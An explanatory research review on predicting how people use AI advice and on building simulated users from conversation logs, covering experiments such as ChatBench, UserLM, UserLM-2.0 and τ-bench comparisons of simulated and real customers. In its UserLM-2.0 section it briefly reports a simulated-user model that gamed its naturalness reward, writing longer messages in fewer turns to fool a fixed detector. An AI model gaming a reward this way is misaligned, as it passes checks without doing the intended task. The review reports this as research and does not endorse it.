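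Noti and Chen tested whether people did use it by running an experiment with 1,096 participants, each of whom assessed 50 defendants. Everyone first made an estimate alone, and five groups differed in when the algorithm's estimate then appeared. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 30% for a defendant who kept to the terms scores 0.91.

| When advice appeared | Average score | Influence of advice |
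|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the trained model chose | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when the algorithm was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

Influence is the distance a person's estimate moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If someone starts at 20%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 30%, the influence is 0.25.

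The trained model correctly chose whether to give advice 74% of the time. The people it advised scored significantly higher than those who always saw advice, but the gain was small (0.011). The risk algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The last row, which requires knowing the outcome in advance, indicates how much a better model might add.

People advised by the trained model had a better average score, although they missed more of the defendants who went on to break the terms. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, they classed 51% of these defendants as low risk, compared with 42% for people given constant advice and 36% for people given none. But they wrongly classed far fewer of the other defendants as high risk. A predictor trained only on the average score would show this tradeoff simply as an improvement, and a court might disagree.

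A developer who changes when advice appears also changes the behaviour that a response model was trained to predict. People who received advice at random moments gave it more than twice as much weight as people who received it every time, and better timing cannot explain the difference. Within the random group, those who happened to receive less advice also gave it more weight (a correlation of −0.29). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, though they caution that their design does not isolate the cause of the difference between groups. Whatever the cause, a response model fitted to the constant-advice group would have badly underestimated how strongly people react to occasional advice.

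Repeated advice shifted even people's first estimates. Participants who never saw advice put the risk at zero in 10.5% of cases, and they were more accurate than usual in those cases. The algorithm never gave an estimate of zero, and people who saw its advice every time almost stopped giving zero as well. Records of how people work alone can therefore become outdated once those people have used an assistant for a while.

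### Adherence

The simplest response model is a single number, the probability that the person follows a piece of advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this probability the adherence level, θ, and lets it depend on the situation and the advice. Because θ can vary with the advice, the best advice can differ from the best action. Suppose the best move in a game is worth 10 points, but a player will follow advice to make it only 40% of the time and will otherwise make a move worth 4. The expected value of recommending the best move is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. If the second-best move is worth 8 and the player will follow that advice 90% of the time, the expected value of recommending it is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6.

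Chen, Li and colleagues also let the system give no advice, and they subtract a fixed penalty β each time it does advise. The system intervenes only where help from that point on is worth at least β more than leaving the player alone. They tested this on a simplified version of the game Flappy Bird, where a bird collects stars and must avoid walls. When β was 0.3, a simulated player who chased stars received advice mainly where there were walls, and one who avoided walls received it mainly where there were stars.

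No people took part in the experiment. The researchers set adherence at 0.9 for most advice and 0.7 for the boldest move, and their algorithms learned to advise simulated players who followed this model exactly. The experiment shows that a system can find good advice efficiently if people's adherence is stable. Noti and Chen's scarcity effect suggests that it is not, because adherence may depend on how often the system gives advice.

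Some models, such as the one in *When not to help* (2025), simplify further by assuming that the advice is always correct. A person who follows it is then always right, and a person who ignores it performs as if working alone. Such a model can describe people who neglect good advice but not people who accept bad advice, who matter at least as much for most real assistants.

More recent experiments suggest that a single probability omits much of how people use advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied how people revise their beliefs after a recommendation from an AI system whose workings they cannot see. Its results suggest that people are slow to change their initial view, that their confidence affects how far they move, and that they treat confirming and contradicting advice differently. The experiment gave advice only in words, and its proposals for future work include testing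 calibrated probabilities and confidence intervals, which people might weigh differently.

People's use of AI advice also varies with their profession and how they judge their own ability. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews research finding that people often discount advice that is far from their own first judgement, but that clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. People who overestimated their own ability relied too little on an accurate AI system. A model trained on thousands of responses from the general public may therefore still be wrong about doctors.

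A larger model trained on many kinds of human behaviour might remove the need for a new model for each profession and task. CENTAUR, a language model fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments, is an attempt at this. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that CENTAUR's answers differed notably from people's when small changes to a question's wording greatly changed its meaning. They recommend checking such models against human responses for every new application, which would bring back some of the work a general model was meant to avoid.

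### Learning the task from what a participant sees

A model trained on correct answers needs no human responses. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed using such models to choose which explanations of an AI system's predictions to test in a user study. Their method, SimEvals (short for "simulated evaluations"), has three steps.

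First, the researcher turns the planned study into data. Each example contains exactly the information a participant would see, such as a case and an explanation, and the correct answer to the study's question. Second, the researcher trains a neural network, the agent, to give that answer, which corresponds to the practice round in which participants learn from feedback. Third, the researcher tests the agent on new examples. Training a separate agent for each kind of explanation shows which explanations contain information that helps with the question.

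Chen, Johnson and colleagues tried four well-known kinds of explanation. Three of them give a score to each feature of a case, such as a person's age or the length of a piece of furniture:

- LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near the case, and the scores are the weights in that formula.
- SHAP divides the model's prediction among the features, so that each score is one feature's contribution.
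- A GAM is itself a predictive model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, and the scores come from these curves.

The fourth, Anchors, gives feature values or ranges that are enough to fix the model's prediction.

Participants in the study also answered different kinds of questions. In forward simulation, they predicted the model's output for a given case. In the counterfactual task, they saw a piece of furniture with its height, length and predicted price, and said whether the price would rise if the piece were longer. In the data-bug task, they looked at plots of a model's behaviour and said whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average age before training it.

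The same explanation can help people answer one question but not another. Suppose that the predicted price of a table rises with length up to 150 cm and then falls. At 160 cm, the length may still make the table more expensive than average, so SHAP gives it a positive score, although a longer table would be cheaper. LIME's score is negative because it approximates the slope of the price at 160 cm. People can therefore use its sign directly to answer the counterfactual question of whether a longer table would cost more.

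The table compares agents with people. The agents had 1,000 training examples, except for data bugs, where each example had 1,000 data points. The human results for forward simulation come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two questions, Chen, Johnson and colleagues recruited 20 people for each kind of explanation, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | Information given | Agent accuracy | Human accuracy |
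|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
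| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The method identified the helpful explanations each time. Both agents and people did best with LIME on counterfactual questions, by a wide margin, and with SHAP and GAM on data bugs. The researchers also used the agents to design the study. With one data point per example, the agent using SHAP found the data bug only 63% of the time, so the researchers gave people plots of 1,000 points.

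### Why differences carried over and levels did not

Large differences carried over because they reflect whether the answer can be worked out from the information. An explanation that contains nothing relevant to the question won't help a network or a person much. If it contains a simple clue, like the sign of LIME's score, a network and many people will find it. An agent's success therefore shows only that the explanation contains the necessary information. Its failure is good evidence against the explanation, if the agent is a competent learner and people bring no useful knowledge of their own.

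People's accuracy was 12 to 36 percentage points lower than the agents'. People had 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, while the agents had up to 1,000 examples. This difference in practice does not fully explain the gap, because one agent reached 93% on counterfactual questions with LIME after only four examples. A network processes every number exactly, whereas people can lose interest and have to notice which number matters. With LIME, only some people noticed. The confidence interval for the LIME group implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 28 points.

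Small differences between agents do not reliably predict differences between people. On counterfactual questions, the agent with SHAP scored 4.6 points higher than the agent with no explanation, but people with SHAP scored 7.2 points lower than people with none. The experiment had only 20 people per group, too few to settle such comparisons. Given the spread of scores, it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points between LIME and SHAP, and 13 or 14 between SHAP and GAM. Detecting a five-point difference would take roughly 140 people per group. The lack of a significant difference between SHAP, GAM and no explanation is therefore weak evidence that they are equally unhelpful.

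People with SHAP scored 41%, and the confidence interval was entirely below the 50% expected from guessing. Some were probably applying a wrong rule, such as "a positive score means a longer item costs more". Participants in a pilot study had drawn this rule from the instructions, so the researchers shortened them to discourage it. An agent trained on correct answers would learn to drop or reverse a rule that failed, so it cannot represent people whom an explanation misleads. A response model can represent such people if its training data include them.

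The pilot studies also showed that people struggled with three or more features, so the researchers described the furniture with only two. These changes were sensible, but they removed some reasons people might fail where an agent succeeds. People and agents may agree less in a real product with thirty features and a crowded screen. Chen, Johnson and colleagues intend the method for screening explanations before a user study, and they advise against using an agent's accuracy to predict people's accuracy.

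### Simplified tasks and real decisions

In forward simulation, people predict what an AI system will output. Researchers often use this task to judge explanations, although people normally use AI systems to make their own decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared forward simulation with decision-making. They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI system, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers with either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

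In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other people made their own decisions, some with the AI's recommendation and an explanation, some with only the recommendation, and some without any AI. Buçinca and colleagues found that the preferred explanation depended on the task: 62% preferred the AI that gave examples in the simplified task, while 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients in the real task. In each task, people also trusted the preferred AI more. The researchers repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

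People's preferences also did not predict their accuracy. In the simplified task, people were right 64% of the time with either explanation. In the real task, overall accuracy again did not differ significantly, but when the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with examples and 48% of the time with ingredients, the explanation they preferred.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, and they found the ingredients more demanding in that task. When making a real decision, they can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task, eight preferred the examples, as people had in the simplified task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

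This limits what the comparison between SimEvals and people can show. Participants in the furniture study had to answer from the numbers on the screen and were told to ignore what they knew about furniture. Like Buçinca's first group, they could not avoid engaging with the explanation. An explanation that helps both an agent and an attentive participant may be of little help to someone in a hurry.

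Response models can inherit a similar bias from their training data. Vodrahalli and colleagues, and Noti and Chen, had participants commit to an answer before seeing any advice. This lets researchers measure how much the advice changes people's answers, but it also makes people think about the problem first. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which answering first led to more accurate final decisions. Many assistants show their answer immediately, so researchers need data from people who saw advice that way to predict how people will use these assistants.

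The data must also include enough cases in which the AI is wrong, since that is where the explanations differed. Each person in the real task saw only three wrong recommendations with each explanation. If the observed rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would be right 77.7% of the time with ingredients and 76.5% with examples, which reverses the order for an AI that was right 75% of the time. This calculation is only illustrative, because the difference on correct recommendations (81% against 78%) was not significant. But a predictor trained on overall accuracy with one AI could easily rank the explanations wrongly for a more accurate AI. Predicting people's accuracy separately for right and wrong advice would avoid this.

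A predictor trained on users' ratings of advice can be wrong about how the advice affects their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. A model trained on these ratings would have wrongly predicted that the chatbots influenced donations.

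Those participants could also question their adviser, but the response models above treat advice as one message followed by one decision. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, most research on AI-assisted decisions does the same. A chatbot's advice depends partly on what the person asks and how they reply to its first answer, so a model of the user has to predict those messages as well as the final decision.

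## Building simulated users from records of human conversations

A simulated user reads the conversation so far, writes the next message, and eventually gives an answer or stops.

### Prompts, personas and fine-tuning

The easiest way to make a simulated user is to give an ordinary chat model a role and a goal, without using any human data. In the prompt, the researcher tells the model that it is a human user who wants, for example, a short wedding speech, and asks it to write that user's next message. The researcher can also add a persona, a short description of the user, such as someone impatient who wants quick answers, again without human data.

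A researcher can build a simulated user by fine-tuning a language model on recorded conversations, training it to produce each human message from the conversation that came before it.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, built simulated users by all of these methods from the same underlying model. They judged each by how well an assistant trained against it later handled real requests. Personas gave better results than a bare role and goal, and fine-tuning gave better results than personas. A larger underlying model improved the fine-tuned simulated user but made no clear difference to the one with personas.

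Chat models prompted to act as users probably fall short because they have already been trained at length as assistants. They write complete, orderly and cooperative messages, while people leave things out and explain them later. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and also found the simulated users more uniform and cooperative.

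*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily a model prompted to act as a user drops that role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. Someone who needed help could not supply one, but GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer in about 61% of cases. A simulated user like this has an assistant's knowledge and also behaves like one, so it is a poor guide to how often people make mistakes.

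### The ChatBench experiment

To train a simulated user that makes mistakes where people do, researchers need conversations about questions with known answers, and a record of each person's final answer. Chang and colleagues collected these for *ChatBench*, using 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The questions cover elementary, high-school and college maths, conceptual physics, and moral judgement.

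The main study had 650 participants, and two pilots had another 160. Each person first answered a few questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B and did not say which it was. Participants had to send at least one message per question and could not paste the question into the chat, because pasting it would have repeated the benchmark.

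In the answer-first condition, people answered each of the nine questions alone before they opened the chat. In the direct-to-AI condition, they could use the chatbot right away, as most people probably would outside a study. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations, each with the person's final answer, and 7,148 answers that people gave without AI.

Chang and colleagues also ran each chatbot alone, 50 times per question. In one version, it had to reply with a single letter, as several public leaderboards require. In the other, it could reply at length to the question and options, and GPT-4o extracted the final answer. The free-text scores differed from the accuracy of people using the chatbot by an average of 10 percentage points, and the single-letter scores by 21. The table uses the free-text scores and the direct-to-AI condition.

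| Chatbot | Subject | People alone | People with chatbot | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Elementary maths | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| | High-school maths | 41% | 70% | 85% |
| | College maths | 28% | 52% | 73% |
| | Conceptual physics | 55% | 84% | 97% |
| | Moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 72% |
| Llama | Elementary maths | 81% | 86% | 88% |
| | High-school maths | 45% | 62% | 64% |
| | College maths | 40% | 46% | 41% |
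| | Conceptual physics | 46% | 67% | 62% |
| | Moral scenarios | 79% | 72% | 49% |

Averaged over the five subjects, the 25-point gap between the two chatbots shrank to 9 points when people went directly to the chatbot and to 5 points when they first answered on their own. On moral scenarios, people using Llama scored 23 points higher than Llama alone, but they did at least as well without it. Single rows are imprecise. For example, the two groups of people answering college maths alone scored 28% and 40%, though they should have scored about the same.

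AI-alone accuracy was also a poor guide to which questions people would get right. Across questions, its correlation with the accuracy of people using the chatbot was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. Only a few people answered each question with each chatbot, so the accuracy estimates are noisy, which lowers the correlation. But Chang and colleagues calculated that if the two accuracies differed only by noise, the correlation would be between 0.88 and 0.94.

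The chatbot's own accuracy was even worse at predicting how much people improved on a question, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27. A linear formula that combined the chatbot's accuracy with people's unassisted accuracy reached 0.55 in the answer-first condition and 0.63 in the direct-to-AI condition when fitted to these same questions.

### What people did differently from the benchmark

A conversation resembles the benchmark if the person restates the question almost exactly, the chatbot answers it, and the person submits that answer. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations and found that only 34% met this description.

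Departures from it caused many of the errors. More than 300 conversations with GPT-4o ended in a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 of its runs alone. The chatbot gave the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of them, the person's first message did not closely restate the question. People often asked a related question that left out something essential, such as a number in a maths problem.

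Departures also led to some correct answers. When people correctly answered questions that a chatbot alone got right less than 10% of the time, the chatbot had given them the right answer in nearly half of the conversations, so a different wording had evidently helped. In the rest, people found the answer without being told it. Overall, the chatbots helped more than they hurt. In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using one and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

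A simulated user therefore has to leave out the same things people do, accept some bad answers, and reject others. It is hard to specify in a prompt how often each of these should happen, but recorded human conversations contain that information.

### Turning conversations into training examples

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the simulated user and gave it the same question and options that a participant saw. Its two tasks were to write the first message to the chatbot and, once a conversation was under way, to either write the next message or give a final answer as a single letter.

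They then fine-tuned it on the recorded conversations. A conversation with k messages from the person produces

1 + (k − 1) + 1 = k + 1

training examples: one for the first message, k − 1 for the later messages, and one for the final answer. Suppose that someone sends three messages and then chooses B. The first three examples teach the model to write each message from the question and whatever conversation preceded it. The fourth gives it the whole conversation, with "B" as the correct output, even if the right answer to the question is C. This last example is the only one that trains the model on the outcome.

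The researchers randomly chose 237 of the 396 questions for training, which gave 8,538 examples, and held out the other 159 for testing. For each held-out question, the simulated user had ten conversations with each chatbot, starting with only the question. The predicted accuracy is the share of these conversations that ended in the right letter. The researchers compared the simulated user with people on the held-out questions that at least five people had answered with the chatbot (132 for GPT-4o and 124 for Llama).

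The table shows the correlation between predicted and real accuracy across questions and the average size of the error in percentage points. IQA-EVAL is an earlier simulated user that relies only on a prompt.

| Method | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: error | Llama: correlation | Llama: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, single letter | 0.30 | 31 | 0.21 | 40 |
| Chatbot alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
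| IQA-EVAL | 0.50 | 18 | 0.43 | 22 |
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

Before fine-tuning, the simulated user predicted the ranking of questions less well than the chatbot's free-text score, which involves no user. Its main fault was that it failed to make human mistakes. It reached 100% accuracy on far more questions than people did, since GPT-4o could state the question in full and often solve it without help. Fine-tuning brought the spread of predicted accuracies much closer to the real one. It also made the simulated user's first messages more like people's, raising BLEU, a score for shared word sequences, from 0.10 to 0.26.

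Fine-tuning raised the correlation by 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama. But a developer without a simulated user would use the free-text score, and the gain over that score is 0.14 for GPT-4o and only 0.04 for Llama. A correlation of 0.65 measured on 124 questions has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.74, so the gain for Llama could easily be chance. The free-text score also costs very little, because it only requires running a chatbot on a list of questions, while the fine-tuned model required thousands of conversations with paid participants.

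The comparison may slightly disadvantage the simulated user, because the free-text score averages 50 runs per question and the simulated user's score averages only ten. Suppose people using the chatbot get a question right 70% of the time and the simulated user has the same true accuracy. With ten simulated answers and nine real ones (about the dataset's average per question), the two measured accuracies would still differ by about 17 points on average. The difference would be smaller on very easy questions, but chance must account for much of the remaining error of 15 to 17 points. Running more simulated conversations would remove part of this chance error at little cost.

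The fine-tuned model's correlations are about as high as the linear formula's. But to use the formula on a new question, researchers need people to answer it without AI help, while the simulated user needs no new participants.

The more serious limit is that the test used new questions with the same chatbots, GPT-4o and Llama, that people had used in the training conversations. People may word their messages or check the answers differently with a chatbot that asks for missing details, and the simulated user was not trained on any examples of that. The correlations also compare questions for one chatbot at a time, so they do not show whether the simulated user would correctly predict the difference between two chatbots.

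### Learning wording from chat logs

Ordinary chat logs are far more plentiful than conversations with a known right answer. Naous, Laban and colleagues trained a model, UserLM, on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. After removing near-duplicates, they had 343,951 conversations for training. They never split one user's conversations between training and test data, so the test covered only new users.

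UserLM's training examples have almost the same form as those in ChatBench. A conversation with k messages again gives k + 1 examples, but the last one trains the model to output an end-of-conversation marker instead of an answer. WildChat does not record whether users got what they needed, so UserLM learns what people write and when they stop, but not whether they reach a correct answer.

Each training conversation also needs a description of the user's goal, so that researchers can later direct the model to a chosen task. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions by summarising, in general terms, what the user wanted. The researchers wanted the model to produce its own wording, and a fully detailed summary would have trained it to copy its instructions.

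The eight-billion-parameter version of UserLM predicted real users' messages far better than a prompted chat model of the same size. Its perplexity on new WildChat users was 4.3, compared with 21.4 for the chat model. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 4.3 corresponds to choosing among about four equally likely tokens. In the test where the assistant asks the user for the answer, UserLM stayed in the user's role 94% of the time. It was also much better than prompted models at ending conversations where real users had ended them, which prompted models rarely did.

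A model trained only on outcomes would not learn any of this. A record that someone answered wrongly does not show that they left out a number in their first message and gave up after the second reply. A developer who wants to fix an assistant needs to know where the conversation went wrong.

UserLM gives less clear evidence of how often assistants succeed. Naous, Laban and colleagues had simulated users bring 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. The researchers regard the lower figure as more realistic, but they did not have people do the same tasks. UserLM mentioned only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for the prompted GPT-4o, and it often added demands of its own, such as a particular name for a function. The lower score is a useful warning if real users leave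 out details and add demands as often as UserLM does, but otherwise UserLM caused some of the failures itself.

Its successor, UserLM-2.0, addresses this problem. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, first fine-tuned a model on WildChat and then used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high reward. The reward for a simulated conversation is

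reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

- Quality is 1 if the simulated user avoids copying its instructions, repeating itself and switching to the assistant's role, and 0 otherwise.
- Coverage is the share of the task's requirements that the simulated user mentions.
- Naturalness is 1 if a second network, trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, classifies the messages as real, and 0 otherwise.
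- Termination is 0.2 for ending the conversation after mentioning every requirement, −0.2 for ending it too early, and 0 for never ending it.

A simulated user that mentions four of five requirements, passes as real, and then stops earns 1 × (0.8 + 1 − 0.2) = 1.6.

In early experiments with a fixed detector, the simulated user itself over-optimised, reaching the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the latest simulated conversations.

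A conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, ended, covered at least 80% of the requirements, and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 13.0% for the original UserLM, 6.7% for a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for real conversations. On tasks with seven requirements, only 12.6% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid.

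The threshold for passing as human was lenient. One of the three detectors was trained specifically to recognise the simulated user being tested. On average, it gave UserLM-2.0's conversations a 9% probability of being real, compared with 96% for real conversations. The same model before reinforcement learning, tested with its own detector, averaged 25%. Reinforcement learning kept the simulated user on task, but apparently left a pattern that a specialised detector could find more easily.

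UserLM-2.0 came closer than prompted models to the pace at which people explain what they want. Real users had stated 56% of their requirements by the end of their first message, while two prompted models had stated 70% to 77%. Real users also used 34 words per requirement, compared with 59 for UserLM-2.0 and 77 or more for the prompted models. An assistant that does well only when it receives the whole request at once would look better with a prompted user than with a real one. But no part of the reward depends on whether the assistant's final answer is right or whether the user would accept it.

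### Learning what users leave unsaid

People do not always tell an assistant that its reply was bad. Someone who gets useless instructions for building a browser extension may type "try something different", or reword the request without comment. A model trained only on the messages has no separate record of what the person thought of the reply.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated users to write an assessment before each new message. The assessment, which the assistant never sees, contains a short first-person thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a statement of whether the assistant followed the instructions and whether the user will criticise, praise or do neither, and a few words of feedback.

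WildChat's users left no such assessments, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer what each user had thought from the conversation up to and including the user's next message. This produced 238,636 assessments. Users openly criticised the assistant in 14% of them and praised it in just over 1%. In the remaining 85%, Gemini inferred a rating for a user who had expressed no opinion.

Ratings from actual people are a better test. In conversations from SimulatorArena, a separate dataset in which people rated the assistant, the trained models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted versions of the same models. The improvement was statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. A correlation of 0.4 is too weak to predict one person's opinion, though the models' ratings might help to compare assistants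 over many conversations.

Adding the assessments also made the models slightly less likely to criticise the assistant. On held-out WildChat conversations, the largest model with assessments criticised the assistant in 56% of the cases where real users had, compared with 61% for the same model trained on messages alone. Both models would make an assistant look somewhat better received than it was.

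A wrong answer can have a predicted rating of 5, because the researchers told Gemini to consider only what an ordinary user could check at a glance, such as the format or a skipped part of the request, and not to verify facts. A simulated user trained on these labels should therefore be satisfied with a wrong answer that looks complete. Many real users would be too, so it may still be a fair model of satisfaction.

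Of these fine-tuned models, only the one from ChatBench learned from people's final answers. UserLM and UserLM-2.0 learned wording, pace and when to stop, and the models with hidden assessments also learned from another model's guesses about satisfaction. Naous, Laban and colleagues suggest starting from UserLM when training models to simulate particular groups of users, since this should take less data. The same approach might work for outcomes. A model could learn how people write from several hundred thousand logged conversations, and how often they end up wrong from the few thousand that include people's final answers.

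## How closely simulated users match real ones

A simulated user can agree with real users in four respects, and agreement in one does not guarantee agreement in another:

- Wording: its messages resemble people's in length, tone and how much they reveal.
- Decisions: it accepts, questions or rejects a reply, or gives up, where people would.
- Task outcomes: its conversations succeed as often as theirs.
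- Ranking: the assistant that does best with the simulated user also does best with people.

It is easy to confuse task outcomes with ranking. Suppose that three assistants have these success rates with real users and with two simulated users:

| Assistant | Real users | Simulated user 1 | Simulated user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 85% | 56% |
| B | 57% | 80% | 57% |
| C | 54% | 76% | 58% |

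Simulated user 1 overstates every success rate by 22 to 25 points, but it ranks the three assistants correctly because its errors are nearly the same for each. Simulated user 2 is never wrong by more than 4 points, but it reverses the order. A company choosing between the assistants should therefore rely on simulated user 1, while a health service that needs to know how many patients will get the right answer should rely on simulated user 2.

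### Wording in customer-service conversations

Two comparisons of simulated and real users are based on τ-bench, a benchmark for AI customer-service agents. In each task, a language model plays an airline or retail customer with a written goal, such as returning an air purifier. The agent talks to this customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow the company's rules. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the one state counted as correct and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

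For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Twenty-seven of the simulated users were general-purpose models given only a prompt, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other four, including UserLM, were models fine-tuned to simulate users or to sound human. None of the 31 had learned from the conversations in this study.

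GPT-4o, playing the customer, differed from people in several ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, one participant gave only a name and postcode when asked for identification, and was not sure which order to return. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the user, wrote full, friendly sentences and finished in three. When the agent made a mistake, people tended to repeat themselves curtly or complain, while simulated users often apologised and proposed something else.

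In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found similar differences on τ-bench's retail tasks. Their simulated user, a prompted GPT-4o, used polite expressions in 39.2% of its messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8% for people.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers combined six measures into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, how users share information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, and the sixth compares the ratings that the two gave the agent. The index is the simple average of the six. Each behavioural measure is itself an average of scores for individual features, such as the share of polite messages:

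score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the rate for the simulated user and H is the rate for people. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for its share of very short messages under this formula.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31, at 76.0, while groups of participants scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with each other. The four fine-tuned models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. UserLM, which learned from how people write to ChatGPT, scored 62.0. It put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, so its training evidently did not prepare it to play a customer with a detailed brief.

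The researchers also tried to improve a simulated user by changing its prompt. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

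Part of that fall may come from the scoring. The largest drop, from 73.6 to 50.1, was in reactions to errors, and it accounts for more than half of the fall in the index. This measure counts words from preset lists across all of the customer's messages, whether or not the agent has just made an error. The formula also magnifies small differences in rare behaviour. Emotional words appeared in 1.3% of messages from both people and GPT-5-mini under the original prompt, which gives a score of 100. With the new prompt, GPT-5-mini's rate was 0.7%, which gives a score of 70. If each of the 50 conversations had eight customer messages, that is a difference of two or three messages.

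With the new prompt, the simulated user also became a worse predictor of how often the agent would succeed with people. This evidence against the prompt is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on word lists. The researchers describe the experiment as small and initial, and they do not conclude that prompting cannot work.

### Decisions in sales conversations

A simulated user's message can be as short and casual as a real user's and still express the wrong decision. In one conversation with an AI sales agent, a real customer wrote "Busy", while a simulated customer given the same conversation up to that point wrote "How much?"

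*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) analysed 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's agent and its customers. The customers were parents seeking partners for their adult children, and 793 of them went on to pay. These parents could decide not to buy, whereas participants in τ-bench studies are given a goal to pursue and so have no reason to lose interest.

Chen sampled 374 conversations and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, Claude received the real conversation so far and a description of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. Claude was given only a prompt and had no training on the service's conversations. A language model then assigned the real and simulated messages each to a stage: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering or deciding. Both messages followed the same conversation, so differences between them are not due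 to differences in the agent's behavior.

| Stage | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

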